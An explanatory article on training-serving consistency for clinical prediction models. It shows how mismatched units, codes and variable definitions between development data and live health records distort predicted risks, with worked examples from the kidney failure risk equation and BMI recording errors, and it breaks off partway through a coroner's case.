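# Training-serving consistency for clinical prediction models: matching variables, units and codes between development data and live health records

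## How a clinical prediction model gets its inputs

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having or developing a condition. Doctors use these models to decide, for example, who might benefit from a statin or which ward patients need closer checks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each model uses input variables, or predictors, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and past diagnoses. Many of these now come automatically from electronic health records. Training-serving consistency is the requirement that each variable have the same meaning, the same unit and equivalent sources when the model runs on live patient records as when its developers fitted it.

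When a computer uses a number from a health record without checking it, an error in the record can affect a patient's care. In February 2021 Britain's National Health Service invited Liam Thorp, a healthy 32-year-old journalist in Liverpool, for a Covid-19 vaccination well before most people his age. His family doctor's record listed his height as 6.2 centimetres instead of six feet two inches, which gave him a body mass index (BMI: weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 28,000, as Hancock (2021) reported in *Man offered vaccine after NHS error lists him as 6.2cm tall*. At the 17.5 stone (about 111 kg) that Hancock gives, a height of 0.062 m produces a BMI of roughly 28,900, so the practice probably had a slightly lower weight on record. His real height produces a BMI of about 31, which is in the health service's obese range (30 to 39.9) but well short of the morbid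 obesity that put him in priority group six.

This was a data-entry error, made when Thorp registered with the practice about a year before. It didn't involve a prediction model or training data. A simple rule compared his BMI with a cut-off, and the rule worked as written. Although a BMI of 28,000 is obviously wrong, the mistake came to light only because Thorp felt odd about going ahead of more vulnerable people and rang to check. Had someone entered his height as 162 cm instead, his BMI would have come out at 42, and he would have received the same invitation from a record that looked ordinary.

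### The formula and its two sets of records

Many clinical models are logistic regressions, which fit on one line:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is an input and each b is its coefficient, the weight that the fitting procedure gave it. The sum in the exponent can be any number, and the rest of the formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. Each coefficient applies only to the version of the input it was fitted to. Multiplying a coefficient for age in years by an age in months makes no sense, but the formula will still return a result.

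The development data are the records developers use to fit those coefficients and first test the model. Serving, or deployment, means running the finished model on current patients. The data for current patients are nearly always separate from the development data and usually come through different software.

### From the bedside to the model

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how data reach a prediction model, based on the team's attempt to predict catheter-related bloodstream infections at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. During collection, staff type values in or devices send them, and the hospital's databases store them. During extraction, an engineer's queries copy the data into a simpler set of tables, usually in a data warehouse, and match the hospital's own terms to standard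 ones. During preparation, researchers clean the tables, calculate the variables they want (such as the highest temperature in the past day) and fit the model.

During serving, a trigger such as a new laboratory result or a 24-hour timer starts this chain for a single patient. The record system gathers the patient's data and sends them in a message to a prediction service, a separate program that prepares the inputs, runs the model and returns a risk. Clinicians see the result as an alert or a flag in the chart. In the scheme of Albu and colleagues, extraction and preparation at this point are meant to repeat the development steps exactly, but many of the more than 40 problems they catalogue interfere with this.

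A hospital's master patient system and its emergency department software may hold different details for the same patient because a correction reached only one of them. A query for emergency patients over 60 then returns different people depending on which system it reads. Albu and colleagues suggest that the model may need to read the data that emergency physicians see. Data preparation can also introduce a temporal leak, in which a value from Thursday is used in a prediction for Wednesday. This can happen in development because the data already include Thursday's values, but a live system making the prediction on Wednesday doesn't have them yet.

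*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The vendor had developed this version with data from three other health systems. The Boston team mapped each input to its local equivalent and retrained the model on about 250,000 of their own adult encounters. The model then scored every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes, though clinicians did not see the scores. Where the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the software filled in room air. This default is reasonable, but a patient on oxygen whose nurse had not yet charted it would be scored as breathing room air.

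### Where the term comes from

Engineers who run machine learning in commercial products encountered mismatches between training data and live data before most hospitals did, and they named the problem training-serving skew. *Towards ML Engineering* (Katsiapis, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google's Sibyl platform, which dates from 2007, included a tool for detecting it. The paper came long afterwards, so the tool may be older than the name.

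Training-serving skew has had more than one definition from early on. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practice, Zinkevich defined it as a difference between performance in training and performance in serving. That difference could come from handling data differently in the two pipelines, from a change in the data between training and serving, or from a feedback loop in which the model's output affects its later input. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for cases where the training code and the serving code compute different values for the same input. They interviewed 36 Google teams and found that checking for this was "perhaps the most important and least implemented" of their 28 tests, although such mismatches had caused production problems for many of the teams. In the same year, Baylor, Breck and colleagues described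 one form of the skew as "a common production headache" in *TFX*, a paper on a machine-learning platform.

Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, report in *USDB* (2026) that their recommendation models still frequently improve in offline tests and then do worse with live users, and they name inconsistent input histories as a primary cause. Engineers now tend to use the narrower definition of training-serving skew. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026), for example, defines it as a discrepancy between the feature values a model received in training and those it receives in production. Medical writers can use the term more loosely. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, an ethics framework, applies it to a hospital whose patients differ in social and demographic make-up from the training population.

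A narrow definition of training-serving mismatch is more useful for clinical work. It covers any difference between how an input was derived in the development data and how the live system derives it.

### Mismatch and real change

The wider term is dataset shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses it for any case where a model underperforms because the data it receives differ from the data used to develop it. In the paper's best-known example, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert from Epic, a large vendor of health record software, in April 2020. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean, and the alert was giving false alarms. Nothing in the paper suggests that the model processed temperatures incorrectly.

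A routine update to the record software can create a mismatch between the development data and the live records by changing how the system defines a variable internally. The model's predictions can then go wrong even though the patients have not changed.

The usual mathematics of dataset shift does not distinguish a change in the patients from a change in how their data are recorded. Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, sets out the standard scheme, where x is the inputs and y is the outcome. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of the inputs. Prior probability shift is a change in p(y), how common the outcome is. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the chance of the outcome given the inputs. If the average creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, rises sharply in March, the hospital may have opened a kidney unit or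 the laboratory may have switched to another unit of measurement, and both would change p(x).

Computing one patient's inputs for the same moment through both the development path and the live path distinguishes a mismatch from a change in the population. If the values differ, there is a mismatch, whether or not the population has also changed. Zinkevich similarly writes that the same example should give exactly the same result in training and at serving, and that a discrepancy "probably indicates an engineering error." A mismatch can in principle be removed, because it arises in software, mappings and procedures that people can repair. Michigan's patients changed with the pandemic, and no repair to the data path could have reversed that. For that kind of change, somebody has to refit the model, adjust it or turn it off.

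In practice, differences in patients and differences in available inputs often occur together. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) concerns models for chronic kidney disease, built on a small public dataset in which 62.5% of people had the disease. The models separated sick from healthy perfectly among the 61 patients in that dataset's test portion. The researchers then tried them on MIMIC, a research database of Boston hospital records, where 23.7% of the cohort had the disease. MIMIC also did not routinely hold seven of the 24 inputs, including urine sugar and appetite, so the researchers gave every Boston patient the same typical values from the training set. The best model did little better than chance on MIMIC. The researchers blame the difference in prevalence most directly for the inflated risk estimates, and they also suspect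 that the original dataset was too easy, so it is unknown how much the missing inputs contributed. Measuring each cause's contribution takes a comparison designed for that purpose, like the one described in the section on live feeds, which divides a performance gap into the effects of time and infrastructure.

### Ranking and calibration, with ten patients

"Little better than chance" describes a model's discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The other usual measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. An example with ten invented patients shows that a model can do much better on one measure than on the other.

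| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Developed the condition | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Three patients fell ill and seven did not, which makes 21 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient had the higher predicted risk in 20 of these pairs, all except the pair of G and H. This proportion, 20/21 or 0.95, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), or c-statistic. Random ranking gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

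The predicted risks add up to 3.0 and three people fell ill, so the model is calibrated in total. Strictly, predictions should match outcomes at every level of risk, so that nine in ten of all patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the outcome. Checking that takes far more than ten people. A common summary is the calibration slope, found by fitting a new logistic regression whose only input is the sum in the original model's exponent. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

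Now let a faulty input halve everyone's risk. The order of the patients is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.95, but the model expects 1.5 cases where there are three. A fault that touches only patient I, turning 70% into 10%, does damage the ranking: the AUROC falls to 0.76. How much harm shows up in the AUROC therefore depends a good deal on whether an error hits everybody alike. (Some hospital scores are not probabilities in the first place. On the Boston sepsis model's scale of 0 to 100, a 60 did not mean a 60% risk.)

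Published studies of ageing models show the same pattern. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found 15 clinical studies that tried to counter dataset shift over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that examined it, while discrimination got worse in only three of 12. The sample is biased towards models that deteriorated, because researchers seldom design a remedy for a model that still performs well, and most of the shifts were probably real changes in patients and care. Even so, a hospital that tracks only the AUROC, which measures discrimination, can miss a loss of calibration.

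### Why the errors are silent, and where they start

A wrong input to a prediction model rarely causes a software error. The formula returns a number between 0 and 1 for any numbers it receives, and the software often fills in a default when a value is missing. The result is a silent error, a wrong output that looks plausible to its reader. Zinkevich warns that machine learning systems suffer from such failures more than other software does. He describes a data table behind Google's app store that had gone six months without an update, without anyone noticing a problem. Refreshing it raised the rate of app installs by 2%.

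Input errors are harder to detect in medicine. An advertising system learns within seconds whether a user clicked, but a predicted ten-year risk of heart disease takes ten years to check. It cannot be checked for a single patient, because a person who stays well is consistent with a risk of 5% or 20%. Treatment adds to the difficulty, since a patient whom the model flags may stay well because the doctor acted. Simple range checks help catch the most obvious errors. Breck and colleagues give the example that an adult's height is "surely between one and ten feet". A height of 6.2 cm fails that check, but the hypothetical 162 cm passes.

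Inputs can go wrong at four points between the patient and the model, the first of which is the variable's definition. "Smoker" may mean anyone who has ever smoked in the development data but only a current smoker in the live record. A variable's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues note that newer, more sensitive assays for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, change how doctors should interpret a detectable level.

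Units can also differ between the development data and live records. American laboratories commonly report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and British ones in micromoles per litre, and for the same blood sample the figure in micromoles is about 88 times larger.

A diagnosis reaches the model as a code, and someone has to decide which codes count as a given condition. When American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the number of codes grew from about 13,000 to 68,000. Fernández-Narro found that this change was a major source of dataset shift in the Boston records and was associated with worse predictions of death in hospital, even after the codes of both versions were grouped into broad chapters. In Britain, a code-mapping fault affected QRISK2, a widely used calculator of cardiovascular risk.

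The last place is the feed, the stream of data that the live model reads. A nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory releases the result at 9:30. If the research database files that result under 8:00, a model in development can use it for a prediction at 8:15, but the live model cannot, because the result does not exist yet. The ByteDance engineers had the same problem with late-arriving records of what users had watched. Timestamps alone did not show which records had reached the live system by the time of each prediction, so the engineers had to track this too.

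## What a wrong input does to the predicted risk

The effect of a wrong input depends on how the formula uses it. Wrong units are the easiest fault to quantify because they multiply every value by a known factor. A creatinine concentration in µmol/L is 88.4 times its value in mg/dL, because a millimole of creatinine weighs about 113 milligrams.

### Inputs that enter the sum directly

In a logistic regression, an input x with coefficient b adds b·x to the sum in the exponent. If the live feed sends x in a unit that makes each value k times larger, the input adds b·k·x instead, and the sum changes by b·x·(k − 1).

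Suppose a model adds 0.8 to the sum for each mg/dL of creatinine, and a patient's other inputs and the intercept add up to −3. With a normal creatinine of 1 mg/dL, the sum is −2.2 and the risk is 10%. If the feed sends the same result in µmol/L, as 88.4, creatinine adds 70.7 and the risk becomes 100% to more than 25 decimal places. Nearly all other patients would also get 100%, or 0% if the coefficient were negative, which is odd enough that somebody may well notice.

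The reverse mistake is much harder to notice because the wrong risks look ordinary. Suppose the developers had fitted the same model to creatinine in µmol/L, which makes the coefficient 0.8/88.4, or about 0.009, and the live feed sends mg/dL. Creatinine then adds almost nothing to the prediction, so all patients get roughly the risk the model would give them at a creatinine of zero. The patient with a level of 1 mg/dL gets a risk of 4.8% instead of 10%. A patient with the same other inputs and a level of 4 mg/dL, usually a sign of badly damaged kidneys, gets 4.9% instead of 55%.

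### Log-transformed inputs and the kidney failure risk equation

Developers often use the logarithm of laboratory values that differ between patients by a factor of a hundred or more. Since ln(k·x) = ln x + ln k, a unit error that multiplies the value by k then changes the term from β·ln x to β·ln x + β·ln k. The added β·ln k is the same for every patient and is usually small enough that the predicted risk is still believable.

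One example is the kidney failure risk equation, which doctors use to estimate the chance that someone with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. The basic version has four inputs: age, sex, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood) and the albumin-creatinine ratio (a measure of how much protein leaks into the urine). Some record systems calculate the equation automatically, according to *Clinical Decision Support Tools in the Electronic Medical Record*. The guideline body NICE recommends it to family doctors in England, according to *Analysis of the kidney failure risk equation implementation in routine clinical practice*, a study of patients in Glasgow.

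Tangri, Grams and Levey (2016), in *Multinational assessment of accuracy of equations for predicting risk of kidney failure*, give the original five-year version as:

risk = 1 − 0.9240^exp(S)

S is the sum of four terms. Each one takes a value for the patient, subtracts a fixed reference value and multiplies the difference by a coefficient:

| Term | Patient's value | Reference value | Coefficient |
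|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Age in years, divided by 10 | 7.036 | −0.2201 |
| Sex | 1 for a man, 0 for a woman | 0.5642 | 0.2467 |
| eGFR | eGFR divided by 5 | 7.222 | −0.5567 |
| Ratio | Natural logarithm of the albumin-creatinine ratio | 5.137 | 0.4510 |

The equation has a different form from a logistic regression because it comes from a survival model, which describes the time until an event. The baseline, 0.9240, is the probability that a patient with S = 0 goes five years without kidney failure.

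The ratio must be in milligrams of albumin per gram of creatinine (mg/g). Many laboratories report it in milligrams per millimole (mg/mmol) instead, which divides the number by 8.84. For a 70-year-old man with an eGFR of 30, a ratio of 1,000 mg/g would be reported as 113 mg/mmol. The table gives his predicted risk with the correct input of 1,000 and with 113 entered by mistake.

| | Ratio entered as 1,000 | Ratio entered as 113 |
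|---|---|---|
| Age term | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Sex term | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| eGFR term | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Ratio term | 0.799 | −0.184 |
| S | 1.594 | 0.611 |
| exp(S) | 4.93 | 1.84 |
| Five-year risk, original baseline (0.9240) | 32.2% | 13.6% |
| Five-year risk, baseline for patients outside North America (0.9365) | 27.6% | 11.4% |

The wrong unit lowers S by 0.4510 × ln 8.84, which is 0.983, and so divides exp(S) by 2.67. For patients at low risk, the risk falls by nearly the same factor. If the software instead converts a ratio that is already in mg/g, the man's risk rises from 32.2% to 64.7%.

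Both the input and the output look plausible. Some of the patient groups that Tangri and colleagues studied had only dipstick readings, which come from a strip that changes colour with the amount of protein in urine. They converted a reading of one plus to 81 mg/g and two plus to 315 mg/g. A ratio of 113 lies between these values, so a range check would pass it.

Entering a test result in the wrong unit can change the predicted risk more than ordinary day-to-day variation does. *Individual patient variability with the application of the kidney failure risk equation* describes a 50-year-old man with an eGFR of 25 and a urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio of 30 mg/mmol, whose two-year risk of kidney failure is 17%. Day-to-day variation in his test results moves that figure between 14% and 21%. Entering his ratio as 30 mg/g instead of 30 mg/mmol lowers it to 6.7%.

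The error can also change a patient's care. An Austrian *Consensus paper for the standardized laboratory diagnostics of chronic kidney disease* treats a five-year risk below 5% as the reference range and says the result can help decide, among other things, whether a kidney specialist should see the patient. With the unit error, any patient whose correct risk is between 5% and 12.8% gets a result below 5%. For example, the calculated risk for a 70-year-old man with an eGFR of 40 and a ratio of 300 mg/g drops from 6.0% to 2.3% on the baseline for patients outside North America.

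The base of the logarithm can also be mismatched. The formula in the supplement to the Tangri paper gives the term only as "logACR". The Austrian paper specifies the natural logarithm of the ratio in mg/g. A programmer who used base-10 logarithms would get a predicted risk of 6.5% for the first man instead of 32.2%.

Some other changes to its inputs affect the equation much less. Laboratories calculate eGFR from blood creatinine with one of several formulas. Créon, Magnani and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* that the equation performed about equally well with two of them.

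### Why the AUROC can stay the same

If every ratio in a hospital arrives in mg/mmol, S falls by 0.983 for every patient. The order of the patients' risks does not change, so neither does the AUROC, as when the ten invented patients all had their risks halved. But among 100 men like the one in the table, the equation would predict about 14 cases of kidney failure where about 32 occur.

This holds for any number of inputs, provided that the formula adds the logarithm to the other terms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided every ADNEX risk by 100, no woman would reach the 10% threshold that surgeons often use for advanced surgery, yet the AUROC would not change.

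A wrong factor on an input that enters the sum directly has a different effect. In a model with one input, multiplying every value by the same positive number k does not change the order of patients, so the AUROC again stays the same while the calibration slope becomes 1/k. With several inputs, the factor changes that input's weight relative to the others. In the creatinine example, values 88.4 times too large would rank patients almost entirely by creatinine, and values 88.4 times too small would rank them as if creatinine were not in the model. The AUROC usually falls in both cases, but it may not fall far, because age, diagnoses and other blood results carry some of the same information.

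Researchers often rely on the AUROC to judge whether a model works in a new place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* criticises the habit of calling a model validated once its c-statistic passes a target such as 0.7 or 0.8, and says such criteria have no scientific basis. The kidney equation would pass that test as easily with the wrong unit throughout as with the correct one.

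### When the fault reaches only some patients

If a hospital group takes results from two laboratories and only one reports in the wrong unit, that laboratory's patients move down the risk ranking. This can change the AUROC, by an amount that depends on which patients are affected.

A hypothetical well-calibrated logistic model has an AUROC of 0.90, and its sums follow bell curves of equal width among the sick and the healthy. The faulty laboratory tests half of the patients in each group and lowers their sums by 0.983, as in the kidney equation. In a quarter of all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, only the sick patient's result comes from the faulty laboratory, and the model ranks 82% of these pairs correctly instead of 90%. In another quarter, only the healthy patient's result comes from there, and the model ranks 95% correctly. The remaining pairs stay at 90%. Overall, the AUROC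 falls from 0.90 to 0.89, which most people would attribute to chance. Yet half of the patients now have risks that are much too low, and a correct 30% appears as 14%.

*CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool that puts artificial errors into data tables, classifies errors by whether they occur at random, depend on another column, or depend on the value itself. A wrong unit from one laboratory is the second kind because it depends on the place of testing, and sicker patients may go to particular places. If the fault in the example above affected all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, the AUROC would drop to 0.82. If it affected only the healthy patients, the AUROC would rise to 0.95, and the model would seem to have improved.

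*The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* reports on more than 6,000 regression models whose training and test data had sometimes gone through different cleaning steps. The mismatches could change performance meaningfully and sometimes improved it, so a good test result is weak evidence that the inputs match.

### Trees, cut-offs and standardised inputs

Many newer clinical models combine decision trees. A tree sorts patients by cut-offs, such as a creatinine above 1.5 mg/dL, and gives each final group a risk based on the outcomes of similar patients in the development data. When creatinine arrives in µmol/L, practically everyone lands above every creatinine cut-off. The predicted risk cannot climb to 100% as it does in the regression, because a tree can only return values set during development. Instead, the model treats all these patients as if they had severe kidney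 failure, and their predicted risks may be high but believable.

Taking the logarithm makes no difference to a tree, because it leaves the order of the values unchanged. Smaller conversion factors move only some patients into the wrong group. Suppose a tree splits the albumin-creatinine ratio at 30 and 300 mg/g but receives values in mg/mmol. Patients with true ratios of 20 or 280 mg/g stay in the right group, while patients at 200 or 1,000 mg/g drop one group. Models that divide an input into categories, including the points scores that doctors add up by hand, behave the same way.

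Neural networks and many regressions standardise each input by subtracting the variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the live system uses the mean and standard deviation from the development data, a wrong unit produces an extreme value. With a mean of 1.1 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 0.5, a normal creatinine that arrives in µmol/L as 88.4 becomes a value about 175 standard deviations above the mean. Some software caps such values at a limit, which makes the fault harder to notice because every patient is given the maximum.

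If the live system instead recalculates the mean and standard deviation from current patients, the factor k cancels and the unit error disappears. Recalculating also removes any real difference between current patients and those in the development data. On a ward where everyone has failing kidneys, the average patient would get the same standardised creatinine value as an average patient in the development data.

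In their paper on *JENGA*, a framework for studying such faults, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021) write that almost all common machine-learning models are susceptible to errors in serving data. The typical causes they name are bugs in the code that prepares the data and unexpected changes in outside data sources.

### Noise and offsets

Units are a tidy case, because the conversion is exact. Often the live system records the same quantity by another method, such as a patient's own report of weight instead of a reading from a scale. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe such differences with a model from the statistics of measurement error:

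W = ψ + θX + error

X is the more precise measurement and W is the less precise. The offset ψ is a constant difference, as when a new brand of glucose monitor reads a little high for everyone. The multiplier θ covers differences that grow with the value, as when heavier people understate their weight by more. The error term is random scatter with standard deviation σ.

When there is scatter, Luijken and colleagues' multiplier θ acts differently from a unit factor. Changing the unit scales the true value and the scatter together, so a one-input model ranks patients as before. The multiplier scales only the true value, so a θ of 2 doubles the true value relative to the scatter and raises the c-statistic.

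The team simulated 432 scenarios. In each, they generated 2,000 patients for development and 2,000 for validation, fitted a logistic regression to the first group and tested it on the second. They repeated the validation 10,000 times. The models had one or two inputs. The true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the scatter had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 in each of the two settings. The offset at validation was 0 or 0.25, and θ was 0.5, 1 or 2.

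The effects were largest in the models with one input. When the measurements were noisier at validation than at development, the average c-statistic fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on θ. The calibration slope was between 0.25 and 0.43, so the predicted risks were far too extreme. This happens because noise produces some of the extreme values at validation, but the model still applies the coefficient estimated from the cleaner development data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 80% of the variation in W reflects real differences between patients. With a standard deviation of 2, only 20% does, so a coefficient that suits the cleaner data is roughly four times too large for the noisier data.

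More precise measurements at validation improved discrimination, raising the c-statistic from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78, but the calibration slope was between 2.16 and 3.16. The regression coefficient was small because it was estimated from noisy data, so predictions from better data stayed too close to the average. A hospital that improves its measurements could therefore raise the c-statistic and still make the predicted risks less accurate.

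An offset of 0.25 had no visible effect on the c-statistic and little on the slope, but it raised the predicted risks overall. In the scenarios with noisier validation data, the average shift was 0.22 on the log-odds scale, so the predicted odds were about 25% too high. The same happens in the kidney equation, where using the wrong unit adds an offset on the log scale.

When the scatter was the same in both settings and there was no offset or multiplier, the c-statistic at validation matched the one at development and the calibration slope was 1, even with very noisy data. Luijken and colleagues conclude that measurement error does not spoil calibration unless the error differs between development and use. They therefore advise against collecting development data more carefully than ordinary clinics will, since a model fitted to such data will predict risks that are too extreme in practice.

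The same reasoning applies to units. If a developer fits the kidney equation to ratios in mg/mmol and then serves it ratios in the same unit, the constant will be different, but the predicted risks will be the same.

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, reversed the sign of resting blood pressure in a dataset of 303 heart patients, refitted three models and compared the AUROCs. The logistic regression's AUROC stayed at 0.871, and the largest change among the three models was 0.007. They reversed the sign in both the training and the test data, so refitting the logistic regression reversed the sign of its blood pressure coefficient and left every patient's risk unchanged. The paper presents the results as evidence that AUROC can fail to reveal a fault, but the logistic regression's predictions contained no error to detect. A sign error at serving alone would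 have been a real mismatch. The test set had only 61 patients.

The 432 scenarios vary only the measurement, which isolates its effect, but they leave out much of what real data contain. The scatter follows a bell curve, no model has more than two inputs, and at the highest setting the noise is twice as large as the differences between patients. Most laboratory tests are much more precise than that. Real faults, such as a default for missing values or a forgotten conversion at one site, are also often less evenly spread.

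### The same faults in real patients

Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, tried the idea on real data. In nine cases where the dataset held two versions of the same input, they fitted a model with one version and tested it with the other on the same population. The table shows five of these cases. A calibration intercept of 0 means the predicted risks are correct on average, and a negative one means they are too high.

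| Input at development | Input at validation | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Change in c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the solid part of an ovarian tumour, capped at 50 mm | Same, without the cap | −0.44 | 0.71 | −0.009 |
| Blood-flow score from 1 to 4 | Only the scores 1 and 4 | −0.12 | 0.85 | −0.008 |
| Ovarian cyst with at least 10 compartments | At least 5 compartments | −0.21 | 1.00 | +0.002 |
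| Bowel cancer in first- and second-degree relatives | First-degree relatives only | +0.41 | 1.05 | −0.007 |
| Pregnancy hormone measured in blood | Same hormone measured in urine | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.080 |

The original ovarian model treats any solid part larger than 50 mm as 50 mm, and a programmer copying the model into a hospital's system could easily leave out this cap. Without it, the largest tumours get risks that are too extreme, and the calibration slope drops to 0.71. The c-statistic falls by less than 0.01 from 0.94, which few people would notice. The change in the number of compartments raises the c-statistic slightly while making the risks too high.

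The ovarian cases come from 5,914 women and the bowel cancer case from 19,866 patients, so their results are fairly precise. The pregnancy dataset had only 75 patients. It produced the most extreme results in the study, with slopes from 0.50 to 1.67 depending on which version came first, but the uncertainty around them is wide. In the other cases, the c-statistic always changed by less than 0.01, much less than in the simulations. Luijken and colleagues changed only one input at a time, and they think that changing several could harm discrimination more.

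### Models that predict over time

Many clinical models, like the kidney equation, predict whether an event will happen within a set number of years. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, repeated the simulations for such models in 162 scenarios, with a million patients in each dataset. This time the measurement changed between validation and everyday use.

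The average predicted risk was wrong in every scenario with a difference in measurement. The ratio of observed to predicted survival ranged from 0.89 to 1.19, where 1 is correct. The AUROC was 0.74 without any difference and fell as low as 0.58, mainly because of random scatter. Multipliers without scatter barely changed it, and offsets had little effect either. In the worst cases, the model's predictions were less accurate overall than giving every patient the average risk.

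The same paper offers a way to estimate the damage from input errors before a model goes into use. The team took a published model for the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes, which uses BMI, and supposed that clinics would calculate BMI from self-reported height and weight. They drew plausible ranges for the error from earlier studies of such measurements: an offset between −1 and 0, a multiplier between 0.9 and 1, and scatter with a standard deviation of up to 1.5. They applied errors of these sizes to the BMI values of 15,464 people who had attended a hospital's medical examination programme, and recalculated the risks.

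Discrimination barely changed. The predicted risks were more likely to be too high, by a factor of about 1.5 in the most extreme scenarios. Since the average predicted risk was only about 1%, Luijken and colleagues judged that the error would be unlikely to change any decision, and that a new study to refit the model with self-reported BMI would probably not be worthwhile. The analysis covered only BMI, but they note that clinics may also differ in how long patients fast before a test for glucose, another of the model's inputs.

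## Variable definitions: one name, several quantities

Two programmers can each build an input called "BMI", "hypertension" or "current smoker" and get different values for the same patient. Their versions agree only if they use the same concept, measurement method and period of the record, the same rules for choosing among several values and handling implausible ones, and the same default when they find no value.

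Hypertension can mean a diagnosis in the record, a high reading or a prescription for blood pressure tablets. In *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020) describe QCovid, a model that estimates a person's risk of catching and dying from Covid-19. One of the inputs they tried was "treated hypertension", which excludes people with untreated high blood pressure. They sorted smoking into five categories. Of the 6.1 million adults whose records they used to fit the model, 17% were current smokers and another 21% were ex-smokers. A yes-or-no input called "smoker" could therefore apply to 17% or 38% of the same people, depending on whether it includes ex-smokers.

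A code list for BMI can include more than one quantity. OpenCodelists' *bmi_cod* reproduces the seven codes grouped under BMI in the rules for England's Covid-19 vaccination programme. One of them is for percentage median BMI, a measure used for children, on which a child of average build scores about 100. Software that read this score as an ordinary BMI would classify the child as extremely obese.

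Blood pressure tends to be a little lower when measured at home than in a clinic. Evans, a GP who advises on health data, gives separate codes for patient-reported readings in the talk *Uses & abuses of Terminology Data In Primary Care*. If the development data held only clinic readings, a query that collects every kind of reading introduces the sort of offset that Luijken and colleagues simulated.

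The look-back period is how far back in the record a query searches. In QCovid, a patient counts as taking steroid tablets regularly with four or more prescriptions in the past six months. For severe asthma, the same paper cites the health service's criterion of three or more courses of steroids in 12 months. Someone with three courses in the past year meets the second definition but not the first.

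When the search finds several values, the query has to reduce them to one. Suppose a patient's blood pressure was 158 in March, 141 in June and 133 in September. The highest value is 158, the mean is 144 and the latest is 133, so with a cut-off of 140 the patient has high blood pressure by the highest value and the mean, but not by the latest. QCovid was developed using the latest value of every input.

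The last two choices are how to handle suspect and missing values. A query can accept a BMI of 69, discard it or cap it at a set maximum. If no BMI is recorded, the query can use an average, a deliberately high value or an estimate from the patient's other data. Missing diagnoses are usually treated as "no". For example, Clift and colleagues assumed that patients without a recorded condition did not have it.

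### One supplier, three rules for BMI

BMI has a fixed formula, but three products from Cegedim Healthcare Solutions calculate it under different conditions, according to the company's *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2024). Cegedim sells the Vision record systems to British general practices.

| | Vision 3 | Vision Anywhere | Vision+ calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight check | Warns outside 0.5–180 kg, refuses more than 1,000 kg | Same as Vision 3 | Refuses more than 200 kg, gives no warnings |
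| Patient's age | Height and weight must both date from the 16th birthday or later | Patient must be 18 or over | No rule |
| Age of the height record | No further limit | Taken at 21 or later; for patients aged 18 to 20, taken in the last 12 months | No limit |
| What it saves | Height, weight and BMI | Height, weight and BMI | Height and weight only |

A 30-year-old woman whose only recorded height dates from when she was 19 has a BMI in Vision 3 but none in Vision Anywhere. A 12-year-old gets a BMI only on the Vision+ screen, and it disappears when the doctor saves the entry. A model that read the BMI field would get the woman's BMI in Vision 3 but would have to use its default value in Vision Anywhere, although her height and weight were the same in both.

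Cegedim wrote this explanation for a coroner investigating the death of a 28-year-old man.

### Alexander Reid

*Alexander Reid* (Longstaff, 2024), a coroner's report on preventing future deaths, traces what happened after a clinician recorded the 11-year-old's height as 145 cm and his weight as 145 kg on 6 February 2004. According to his family, Alexander was at his GP surgery for a routine asthma appointment. Those figures give a BMI of 68.97. His BMI at age nine had been 14.88, at which a boy of 145 cm would weigh about 31 kg.

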